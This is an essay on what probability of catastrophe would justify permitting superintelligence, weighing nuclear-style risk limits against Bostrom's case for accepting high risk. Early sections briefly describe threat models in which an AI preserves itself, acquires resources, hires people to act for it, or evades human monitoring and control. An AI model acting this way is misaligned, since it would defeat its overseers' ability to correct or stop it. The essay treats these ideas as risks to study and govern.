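# How much risk of catastrophe would be acceptable before superintelligence is permitted?

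## The decision and the two ways of getting it wrong

Superintelligence is AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but the leading AI companies treat it as close. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote in November 2026 that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming.

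Many researchers think that building superintelligence could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) argues in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that a machine could far exceed people in the abilities that matter for taking over the world, since evolution is unlikely to have brought human brains near the ceiling of intelligence and thinking does not seem to need a biological brain. He thinks such a machine may arrive soon, though he regards this claim as the most open to dispute. Unless its developers align its goals with human values, it may pursue quite different ones. High intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, and almost any goal gives a capable system reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. Häggström adds that present-day systems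 already misbehave in ways their developers have tried to train out of them. A lack of robot bodies would offer little protection, because a system with internet access could persuade or hire people to act for it.

One response would be to ban the development of superintelligence, with the option of lifting the ban later. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of October 2025, calls for such a ban, but none is in force. The closest to one at the end of 2026 are two proposals that AI companies published within hours of each other. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities and to show sufficient safeguards before they build anything more powerful. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants a law under which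 public agencies or licensed third parties could block the training or release of a model. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that neither proposal calls for a halt to development.

The prohibition is hypothetical, but companies already make the decision it would lead to on a smaller scale. A company that starts a large training run or releases a model accepts some level of risk, whether or not anyone has written that level down. Under a prohibition, somebody would have to decide openly, on behalf of everyone, how much risk to accept from superintelligence.

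### How to state what is safe enough

The risk in question is the residual risk, the probability of catastrophe that remains after all safety measures have been taken. Whoever lifts the prohibition accepts that risk.

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm that will be accepted. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) applies this idea from older industries to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, a threshold might be that a new system must not raise the likelihood of a cyberattack costing a stated sum by more than a stated number of percentage points. A threshold could also be verbal ("proceed only if the risk is low"),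 but regulators very rarely accept that as sufficient.

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of AI ability that trigger further safety measures. A typical example is the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Companies use these thresholds because they can test for an ability far more easily than they can estimate a risk. But ability is only a stand-in for risk, because the amount of harm also depends on who can access the model, how many of those people mean harm, and how well society has prepared.

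Capability thresholds have a further defect as a stand-in for risk when the decision is whether to lift a ban. A ban on superintelligence is itself a capability threshold, since it forbids AI above a certain level of ability. It marks the point at which the question of risk comes up, but answering that question requires some other standard, which more measurement of ability will not provide.

Koessler and colleagues would combine the two kinds of threshold. A regulator or company first sets the acceptable level of risk. It then works out how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and at what level of ability the risk would exceed the limit without new safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and reaching it triggers safeguards that bring the risk back under the limit. They recommend that companies rely mainly on the capability threshold for day-to-day decisions, because estimates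 of AI risk are still too unreliable to base a strict rule on.

Koessler and colleagues' first reason for setting a risk threshold is that it ties a company's conduct to the harm society cares about, whereas a capability threshold may single out an ability that proves harmless. A limit fixed in advance also makes it harder for a company to see an estimate and then declare it acceptable, but it gives the company a motive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that separate assessors each judge one step in a chain of events without being asked about the total. These precautions are sensible, but they make the limit's effectiveness depend less on the number chosen than on the honesty and skill of the people who estimate the risk.

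A threshold is one of several criteria for accepting a risk. Under ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", an operator must keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Other criteria require the operator to use the best available technology or to obtain the consent of the people affected. None of these sets a maximum level of risk. If the best known technique for controlling superintelligence left a one-in-five chance of extinction, a developer who used it would satisfy the best-technology rule. ALARP alone could also permit the project if every further improvement were ruinously expensive. Many regulators therefore set an upper limit, above which a risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce, and apply ALARP below it. Consent is a different sort of test because it depends on who has agreed to the risk, and it leaves open how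 much risk they should agree to.

### Lifting too soon and waiting too long

Any rule for ending the prohibition can fail in two ways. First, it may end the prohibition while the residual risk is still too high, and superintelligence then kills everyone or permanently takes away humanity's control of its future. The loss would be some eight billion lives and whatever later generations would have had, and nobody would be able to learn from the mistake.

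The other error is to keep the prohibition after superintelligence has become safe enough. People would go on dying of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured, and everyone would go without the wealth and knowledge it might have brought. Humanity would also remain exposed to other dangers. According to Häggström, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson tolerates some AI risk for this last reason. Aaronson thinks so much else threatens to wipe people out that the hope of being saved by AI is worth some chance of being destroyed by it.

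A stricter threshold makes it less likely that a dangerous system is permitted and more likely that a safe one is held back. Koessler and colleagues count the choice of a ratio between these two errors among the value judgements that anyone setting a threshold must make. Either error can result from putting the threshold in the wrong place or from misestimating the risk. They recommend leaving a margin of safety, and making it larger for harms that are more consequential and harder to reverse. This implies that extinction calls for the widest margin, since it cannot be reversed at all.

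This is a strong but incomplete argument for erring towards delay. A government that keeps the ban a year too long can lift it the next year, but the delay is irreversible for the people who died in the meantime. How much that matters depends on whether one thinks mainly of the species or of the people now alive, and much of the disagreement over acceptable risk starts with this difference.

A good outcome would not prove that the decision had been right. Häggström recalls that before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the problem and found this very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead and the atmosphere did not ignite. We now know that it could not have, but the people in charge did not know that, and they would have seen the same result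 if the danger had been real and they had been lucky.

### Why zero cannot be the standard

With stakes like these the natural reply is that no risk is acceptable. Häggström tests that reply with a pair of taxi rides.

In the first case, a passenger is riding with his two closest relatives when a canal bridge begins to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. In the second, the driver suggests a milder manoeuvre with a 10^-30 chance of a fatal accident. Häggström would not object, because he runs a far larger risk of death whenever he crosses a street.

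He adds that crossing a street has a tiny chance of setting off a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe, and he guesses that this chance too exceeds 10^-30. (The First World War began with a wrong turn and a chance meeting in Sarajevo.) A rule against any risk of catastrophe would therefore forbid people to leave the house. Nor would it favour the prohibition, because a world without superintelligence also has some chance of catastrophe.

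The passenger's answer therefore changes somewhere between a risk of one in a hundred and one of 10^-30. That range spans twenty-eight orders of magnitude, and the example does little to narrow it. The acceptable probability depends on the benefit of taking the risk. A 1% risk looks absurd here largely because the jump saves only five minutes. If someone in the back were bleeding to death and the hospital were on the far side of the canal, many people would tell the driver to jump.

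Häggström compares the driver with Altman, who in August 2025 was about to release the model GPT-5, and finds three differences. The passenger knows the odds, whereas no reliable estimate exists for AI. The stakes are far greater with AI. And the driver at least asks for consent, which Altman does not. Häggström thinks all three oblige the AI company to show more restraint than the driver. The first and third do seem to support this. The second is less clear, because the possible benefits grow along with the possible losses, as he acknowledges, and people who would accept a high risk from superintelligence do so because they think the benefits would be enormous.

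Even a one-in-a-million chance that a model kills eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström considers a great many for one product. He takes this figure seriously but doesn't call it decisive, because decision theorists have never agreed on whether it is sound to multiply a very small probability by a very large loss.

### What companies and governments do now

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. They could define the thresholds by ability, estimated risk or other measures, and they mostly chose ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counts twelve company policies intended to keep risk at an acceptable level. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi,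 Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that companies use their thresholds differently. Meta stops development or release when a threshold is reached, while OpenAI and Anthropic require stronger safeguards at each successive threshold.

A risk threshold needs both a severity of harm and a probability. OpenAI specifies severity in two documents, but gives no probability where it explains how it decides to accept residual risk. The *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote in 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, sets a lower bar that includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

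It has tiers of ability instead. In the top tier for loss of control, a model outperforms the most expert humans in most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading human control. That is not far from superintelligence as defined above. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It decides whether a model has reached a threshold partly by "holistic judgment", and deploys the model only if the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels". To its credit, the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. But an outsider cannot learn from these rules whether OpenAI would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, or one in a million.

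Other decisions depend on marginal risk, the amount by which a model raises the danger above some baseline. Some companies compare the model with what a human could do unaided, others with their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that when the baseline moves, total risk can climb without any single release looking alarming. If each new model may add a tenth of a percentage point to the risk left by the last one, twenty releases can raise the total by two points even though every model passes. Marginal risk makes most sense where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. A superintelligence that escapes human control would be a new danger, and the only baseline would be the risk from rival developers. Koessler and colleagues point out that this comparison leads each company to behave recklessly, in part because it expects the others to.

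The European Union goes somewhat further. Under its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, providers are to set criteria for accepting risk and add a safety margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin must allow for abilities that a model gains after its assessment, abilities that tests miss, and safeguards that users get around. Providers may estimate the risk in words such as "moderate" or "unlikely" instead of numbers. The same researchers find that companies often leave the margin out. They contrast this with aviation, where the American regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents and manufacturers have to meet it.

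No company or government appears to have published a numerical limit on the probability of catastrophe from AI. The most likely place to find one would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. Some researchers want safety cases to show that the probability of catastrophe is below an agreed threshold, but that requires agreeing on a threshold first. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. According to a Chinese news account by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a second member of staff writes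 a dissenting report with an independent assessment of the risk, the training team has to answer it, and each of the senior leaders who then review the case can veto the run. The veto is a real safeguard, but 卜 lists no numerical limit among the requirements, so each leader would still have to decide how much risk justifies using it.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has since started using safety cases, and a model now needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage of development. OpenAI's public proposals are still framed in terms of what models can do. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national regulation that is "capability-based". The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed that November would rest largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts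 the next piece of text. Diario TI points out that the two did not specify where the first limit should lie or who would verify it.

### Answers a billionfold apart

Some individuals have said more about the risk they would accept. Aaronson's limit is a 2% chance of extinction. Below that, he would not consider the danger a good enough reason to stop AI development. He calls this limit a person's "Faust parameter". Häggström declines to give a number for his, but places it far above 10^-30 and far below the present risk, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages.

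The published range is much wider than the gap between these two. One calculation, which counts only the interests of people now alive, gives a break-even risk of about 97%, so even a gamble humanity would almost certainly lose could be worth taking. Limits modelled on nuclear regulation, an approach the computer scientist Stuart Russell has taken up, are at the other end of the range, and the strictest are far below one in a billion per year. The two ends are in different units, since the first figure is the risk from a single decision and the second is a risk per year.

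Each of these figures is a view of how much danger would be acceptable, not a forecast of how dangerous AI is. Two people could agree exactly on the probability that superintelligence ends in catastrophe and still differ by a factor of a billion on the highest probability they would accept before permitting it.

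## Applying nuclear safety limits to the risk of extinction

The people who propose the strictest limits think society has already worked out how to answer such questions. Governments license reactors, chemical plants and aircraft that could kill many people at once, so they have had to decide how rare a disaster must be. They argue that a country that refuses to run a reactor with more than a minute chance of a meltdown cannot consistently let a company take a larger chance of killing everyone, and that the limit for extinction should be lower still because extinction is far worse than a meltdown.

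Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, puts numbers to this argument. In Whitworth's *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, an interview from December 2025, he reasons that if the acceptable chance of a meltdown is one in ten million per year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. On the podcast The Diary Of A CEO that month, he put the limit for a meltdown at one in a million per year, said that some plants get down to one in ten million, and gave a limit of one in 100 million per year for "extinction or loss of control". Koch reports in *Germansplaining* that Russell repeated the figures of one in a million and one in 100 million in a talk in Munich in January 2026.

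Russell's extinction figure is steadier than the meltdown figure he derives it from because he also supports it with the natural extinction rate. He estimates that giant asteroids cause an extinction-level event roughly once every 500 million years. His limit on extinction risk falls between that rate and the record of the best reactors.

Russell would put the burden of proof on the developer. To show that a plant meets its limit, a nuclear operator has to analyse mathematically how its components, backup systems and procedures could fail, and Russell wants AI developers to do the same. He says this would not amount to a ban, but he also reports that the companies say they do not know how to provide such a proof. Until somebody learned how, the requirement would have the same effect as a ban. NDTV reported that at the 2026 AI summit in India, he asked governments to set an acceptable level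 of risk for each type of consequence.

Whitworth lists estimates of the probability of catastrophe from the heads of AI companies, which range from 10% to 25%. These are 10 million to 25 million times the limit of one in 100 million that he wants developers to meet, although the comparison is loose because the limit is a yearly rate and the estimates are not.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) takes its title from the principle applied here, that the bigger the possible disaster, the lower the probability that should make people act. One objection is that anyone could block anything by describing a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a good reason to worry about AI now, but it helps less in deciding when to lift a prohibition, because by then developers would have reduced the remaining risk and the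 objection would apply again.

### What nuclear regulators require

The practice of setting such limits developed alongside nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial reactors, helped pioneer risk analysis. In a 1969 paper, he compared the risks people choose, such as skiing, with those that others impose on them. He estimated that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk when they choose it.

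Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, quote the limits Starr later recommended for nuclear power, which he took from ordinary life. His upper limit was a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per person per year, about the level of routine risk that people normally accept. His design target was a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everyone, or about 10^-8 per year. (The quoted passage also expresses this target as 0.1 deaths per million people, which would be 10^-7.)

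Britain reached similar figures after a public inquiry into a proposed reactor, Sizewell B. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and said that public opinion should underlie the evaluation. In response, HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992. It compares nuclear risks with familiar ones. Rock climbers who go out alone for five hours every weekend have a 1 in 100 chance of dying each year. The average annual risk of dying in a traffic accident is about 1 in 10,000, in a gas fire or explosion at home 1 in a million, and by lightning 1 in 10 million. HSE observes that people want the risks others impose on them to be much lower than those they accept for themselves.

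HSE also distinguishes between accepting a risk and tolerating it. People accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. They tolerate a risk when they live with it to gain some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it, and expect it to be reduced further where possible.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* turned this into a general framework with three bands in 2001. For a member of the public, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, and HSE does not usually require further reductions. Between those levels, the risk is tolerable if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable. HSE describes these figures as guidelines, not rigid benchmarks.

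In the middle band, ALARP weights the comparison of costs and benefits in favour of safety. HSE's benchmark in 2001 for the value of preventing one death was about £1 million. Suppose a new valve would prevent one death on average and cost £1.1 million. The valve would fail an even-handed comparison, but under ALARP the operator has to install it because the cost is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

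The American rules are structured similarly. According to *Affirmative safety* (2024), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants the risk of death from reactor accidents to stay below 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans face. If those other risks came to 1 in 2,000 per year, for example, reactor accidents could add at most 1 in 2 million. Designers must also show that they expect damage to the reactor core less than once in 10,000 years.

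That last figure, a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year for core damage, is a thousand times looser than the one in ten million Russell gave Whitworth. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because core damage need not release much radioactivity. But even for a large release from a modern British plant, HSE's 1992 estimate was only "significantly lower than 1 in 100 000 per annum". Russell says the industry began at around one in 10,000 years and improved on that by a factor of 100 or 1,000, so his starting point is closer to what good plants achieve than to what regulators require. If he began with the American limit on core damage and tightened it by the same factor of 10 to 100, he would allow a chance of extinction between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million per year.

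HSE also warns against taking its smallest numbers literally. When engineers put a plant's chance of failure at 1 in a million, they mean failure is about a hundred times less likely than dangers people can judge from experience, such as dying on the roads. It is unclear whether anyone could demonstrate such a figure for superintelligence.

### From one death to eight billion

The British bands limit the chance that any one person dies. In an extinction everybody dies, so each person's risk of dying that way equals the risk of extinction. A yearly extinction risk of 1 in a million would count as broadly acceptable, and 1 in 10,000 would be just within the tolerable band. At 1 in 10,000, humanity would have even odds of dying out within about 7,000 years. Nobody defends these as limits on extinction risk, but they show that a rule for individual risk does not account for how many people die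 at once.

Regulators therefore treat the risk of events that kill many people separately, as societal risk. They often limit it with an F-N criterion, which sets a maximum frequency (F) for accidents that kill N or more people and lowers that maximum as N rises. HSE's reference point is that an accident killing at least 50 people is intolerable if its frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE later estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded this limit, so it has hardly been absolute in practice.

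To extend the criterion to larger accidents, one has to decide how fast the permitted frequency should fall. The general form is

F(N) = (1/5,000) × (50/N)^k

where k sets the steepness. If k is 1, frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. An accident that kills 500 people may then happen a tenth as often as one that kills 50. For eight billion deaths the limit is 1.25 × 10^-12 per year, or once in 800 billion years, which is nearly sixty times the age of the universe. The expected number of deaths is the same at both ends of the line, one per century.

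If k is 2, frequency falls with the square of the number of deaths, and the limit for extinction becomes about 8 × 10^-21 per year. This steeper line reflects a special aversion to large disasters, because each death in an extinction would count 160 million times as much as a death in an accident that killed 50 people.

Russell is lenient by either calculation. His limits are 800 to 8,000 times looser than the proportional limit. He calls extinction much worse than a meltdown, yet in the Whitworth interview he sets a limit for extinction only 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown. That difference would be proportional to the number of deaths only if a meltdown killed at least 80 million people.

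### The collider case

Physicists have already had to consider a small chance of destroying the world, and they handled it badly. In the late 1990s, some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical speck of matter that would fuse with whatever it touched until it had consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists examined the danger. Both had theoretical reasons to think it wasn't real, but they also used observations to calculate upper limits on the risk. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it, and astronomers do not see stars turning into strange matter at any significant rate.

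One group put the chance of catastrophe below 2 × 10^-8 over the collider's ten-year life and called this "a safe and stringent upper bound". The other said that limits as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected that neither group had asked how small the risk needed to be. With six billion people alive at the time, a 2 × 10^-8 chance of killing everyone amounts to 120 expected deaths. Kent thought it obvious that a collider certain to kill 120 people would never have received permission. He argued that a gamble with the same expected toll is at least as bad, because people are normally averse to risk and losing N lives is at least N times as bad as losing one. The leader of a panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called this multiplication "absurd". Kent also found an elementary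 mistake in the first group's claim that its result made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years, since the result was compatible with a high probability of destroying the Earth within that time.

The second group withdrew its reassurances after Kent's criticism and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. By then the American government had authorised the experiments. Kent understood that it had relied partly on the original version of the group's paper, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again. The physicists' figures were upper bounds on the risk, not estimates of it. The true risk may well have been zero, and the second group thought its theoretical arguments were sufficient on their own. Kent objected to the claim that the upper bounds alone were reassuring.

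Kent derived his own limit from British policy on nuclear waste. The radiological protection board required that the yearly risk of serious harm from a disposal site stay below 10^-5, and that operators keep reducing it until it fell below 10^-6. An accident of this kind would typically kill about five people, roughly a billionth of the world's population, so Kent divided 10^-6 by a billion to get 10^-15 per year. To account for the future generations that extinction would prevent, he multiplied the loss by ten million, which lowered the limit to 10^-22, though he conceded that this step was controversial.

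Kent scales in proportion to deaths, as the gentler F-N line does, but his limit is about a thousand times stricter. Nearly all of the difference comes from the accident he starts with. HSE's line marks the frequency above which a disaster at an industrial site is intolerable, whereas 10^-6 is the level at which the operator of a waste site may stop making improvements. If Kent had used the board's absolute ceiling of 10^-5, his limit would have been ten times looser.

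American limits would give a similar range. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, notes that regulators of food, drugs and pollution commonly treat a 1 in 10,000 risk of causing a single death as unacceptable and may act on a risk of one in a million. Dividing these limits by the eight billion deaths in an extinction gives about 10^-14 and 10^-16, and Kent's figure lies between them. However, some of the American limits apply to a lifetime of exposure rather than a year.

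The following table sets the limits side by side. The expected deaths count only the eight billion people alive today.

| Basis of the limit | Highest permitted chance of extinction per year | Expected deaths per year at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| British ceiling on individual risk | 10^-4 | 800,000 |
| British "broadly acceptable" level | 10^-6 | 8,000 |
| Russell | 10^-8 to 10^-9 | 80 to 8 |
| F-N line, in proportion to deaths | 1.25 × 10^-12 | 0.01 |
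| Kent, present lives only | 10^-15 | 0.000008 |
| F-N line, with the square of deaths | 8 × 10^-21 | 6 × 10^-11 |
| Kent, with future lives | 10^-22 | 8 × 10^-13 |

Kent's more lasting point may be that society should agree on an acceptable limit well before any risky experiment, and that people with no stake in the experiment should help assess whether it meets that limit. At Brookhaven, the physicists estimated the risk first and then declared it small enough.

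Kent also rejected the comparison with asteroids, more than twenty years before Russell used it. Some people involved in the collider decisions had suggested that an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural one, which Kent put at 10^-8 to 10^-9 per year. He asked why one danger should excuse another that people could easily avoid. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent would get little sympathy for pointing out that far more die of natural causes. The asteroid risk may also be partly avoidable, since people could learn to deflect asteroids. Russell's limit therefore has weaker support than it seems to have, because the asteroid rate gives a sense of scale but does not make an added risk of the same size acceptable.

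### Whether the limits stretch that far

The figures in the table span eighteen orders of magnitude, although each starts from a respectable regulatory practice or a natural rate. Much of the spread arises because the rules were written for accidents far smaller than extinction. The limits set by the two F-N lines diverge by a factor of ten between 50 and 500 deaths, and differ by a factor of 160 million at eight billion deaths. Experience with chemical plants does not show which line is right at that scale.

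Industrial accidents also leave survivors who can learn from them. HSE tolerates a risk in the middle band only if somebody reviews it periodically and looks for new ways to reduce it, and nuclear safety improved over decades in this way. After an extinction, nobody would be left to conduct the review. That is a reason to set a stricter limit than the industrial rules imply, but it doesn't determine how much stricter.

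Another difference is that a nuclear limit applies to each plant. If 400 reactors each had a one in a million yearly chance of a meltdown, the world would expect about one meltdown every 2,500 years, which it could bear. Humanity could not recover from even one extinction, so the risk that matters is the total across all developers. A hundred systems that each met Russell's limit of one in 100 million could together pose a risk of one in a million per year.

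Unlike a bare limit, ALARP takes into account the cost of reducing risk. At HSE's figure of £1 million per death, the deaths of all eight billion people would amount to a loss of £8,000 trillion. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth £80 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy, and a developer would have to spend more than that before the cost became grossly disproportionate. Even eliminating a residual risk of one in a billion would be worth £8 million, which a leading AI company could easily afford. ALARP would therefore be a very demanding rule for superintelligence, at least as long as spending more could reduce the risk.

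This calculation is only a rough guide. HSE took its figure from the appraisal of road schemes, which each alter many people's risks very slightly, and says that it is not the value society would put on a real person's life. A more serious problem is that the main way to reduce the risk from superintelligence may be to wait, which would mean losing benefits.

Kent concedes that his limit may be too strict if the benefits count, since a physics experiment has some small chance of leading to a discovery that saves a great many people. But he insists that the experiment's defenders would then have to argue openly that the benefits justify the risk, which is different from claiming that the risk is negligible. Developers of superintelligence can argue from the benefits far more easily than the physicists could, and Kent's demand that they do so openly seems fair.

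A deeper objection is that extinction may not belong on the same line as other accidents. An F-N line hardly distinguishes the death of everyone from the death of all but a few thousand people, who might rebuild. Kent asks whether extinction would be far worse, and says that anyone who thinks so must place a high value on future lives. A steeper line would not capture this difference, which depends on whether anyone survives.

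HSE says in its framework that society regards some risks as unacceptable because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". Extinction must be the clearest example. Taken literally, though, this standard would again require zero risk, which is unworkable. To use this category, a regulator would still need a probability below which a risk no longer counts, and the framework does not provide one.

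I would not conclude from this that nuclear practice is useless here.

The most useful part of the nuclear safety approach is its procedure. Someone sets an upper limit on risk in advance, and the developer has to prove that it complies. Below that limit, the developer must still keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The specific limit has much weaker support, because equally reasonable starting points give limits that differ by factors of thousands or more.

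### Arms races and the price of strict limits

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, think AI developers are abandoning this tradition. They argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations use talk of an arms race with China and speculation about existential risk to justify looser safety standards, especially for military AI. Starr worked during a real arms race, helped to develop the bomb dropped on Hiroshima and thought President Truman was right to use it. Yet he held that in a democracy technologists should only measure the risk, and society should decide how much of it to bear. Khlaaf and Myers West think AI companies are taking over that decision.

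Russell's conversations with the companies' leaders offer some support for this. One chief executive told him that the companies are in an arms race from which none can withdraw, and that only government can stop it. It is harder to show that such talk has weakened any limit, because AI had no numerical limit to weaken. Khlaaf and Myers West have a stronger case when they say that it has helped to keep established limits from being applied. They share Russell's respect for nuclear safety engineering, but they regard the existential risk he wants to limit as speculative.

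The nuclear age was not always cautious, either. Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime bomb project, reportedly said in an interview published in 1959 that he would have stopped the first test if the chance of a global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. Kent could find no calculation behind the figure, and the physicist Hans Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up. If Compton meant it, he was willing to accept a risk to the whole world 300 times Russell's yearly limit in order to win a war. HSE acknowledges that people may tolerate different risks in peace and war.

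Critics of nuclear regulation say that strict safety rules made nuclear power more expensive and slower to build, so countries burned more coal and gas, causing air pollution that kills people every year. HSE's account of how its assessors work shows how costs can mount. An assessor who finds an emergency cooling system too unreliable may demand a second one, then notice that a single electrical fault could disable both and require one of them to run on steam. HSE also reports the argument that fixed limits on individual risk lead regulators to rely on unrealistic worst cases, which makes safety disproportionately expensive.

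How much safety rules add to the cost of nuclear power is still disputed. Even if the critics are right about reactors, they have shown only that regulators can be too strict about accidents that a country would survive. Their argument still matters for superintelligence, because an upper limit on risk like Britain's takes almost no account of benefits. A country that rejected a reactor could get its electricity elsewhere. But if superintelligence could cure diseases that nothing else would cure for decades, a limit that no developer could meet would do far more harm than expensive electricity does.

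## Accepting a high risk for the sake of people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to calculate how much risk would be worth taking to avoid the harm of waiting. Bostrom thinks Russell and others are wrong to compare developing superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Someone who refuses to play can expect to go on living, but everyone alive today will die within decades if nothing changes. Disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people every day.

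He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without surgery, the patient has a small chance of dying on any given day and will almost certainly be dead within months. The operation might kill him, but if it succeeds he gains many healthy years. Whether he should have it, and when, depends on how dangerous it is, how long he would live without it, and whether a better surgeon may soon be available.

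Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist regardless of what is decided. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work. He measures the benefits of superintelligence in quality-adjusted life years rather than income.

### Now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left to live. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. When the yearly risk is constant, life expectancy is one divided by that risk, here about 1,400 years.

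If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below 97.1%. That is the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which launching and not launching are equally good on the chosen measure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the break-even risk would be 33.3%.

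The general formula is

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

Here m0 is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, and m1 is the yearly chance after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q0 before the launch and q1 after it. A life with quality q and yearly risk m is worth q/m on average, so the formula compares q0/m0, which people have now, with a (1 − x) chance of q1/m1. If life after the launch were twice as good, and not only longer, the break-even risk would rise from 97.1% to 98.6%. If people gained only 20 years, the same doubling in quality would raise it from 33.3% to 66.7%.

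These figures apply only if the choice is final. A government that keeps a prohibition in place can lift it later, when safety research may have reduced the risk. Waiting may therefore be better than permitting superintelligence now, even if permitting it now would be better than never doing so.

### Now or later

Bostrom therefore asks how long it is worth waiting. Let m be the background hazard, the chance that an average person dies in a given year while the prohibition lasts. Let k be the yearly rate at which safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. If the risk today is p0, then after t years it is

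P = p0 × e^(−kt)

and the chance that a person alive today is still alive is e^(−mt).

Suppose that the years before the launch count for little beside those after it, as they would if success brought another 1,400. Each person then simply wants the best chance of living through a successful launch. He has to survive until the launch, and the launch has to go well. The probability of both is

S = e^(−mt) × (1 − P)

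Waiting lowers the first factor and raises the second. For someone still alive, a little more delay costs m × (1 − P) per year, because he may die and miss a launch that would have succeeded. It gains k × P per year, because the launch becomes safer. While P is high, the gain is larger than the cost and waiting pays. The best moment to launch comes when the two are equal:

k × P = m × (1 − P), which gives P = m / (m + k)

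With 40 years of life remaining, m is 2.5% a year. If k is 10% a year, the best moment comes when the risk has fallen to 0.025/0.125, or 20%. At that point, waiting another year would lose 2.5% of an 80% chance and gain 10% of a 20% chance, both of which equal two percentage points.

If the risk starts at 50%, an immediate launch gives each person a 50% chance of reaching the long life that follows. After nine years the risk has fallen to 20%. About a fifth of the original population has died by then, but the average person's chance, measured from the start, has risen to 64%. Waiting 39 years for the risk to reach 1% would reduce that chance to 37%, because most people would have died in the meantime. Waiting for a risk of one in a million would take 131 years, and practically nobody alive today would benefit.

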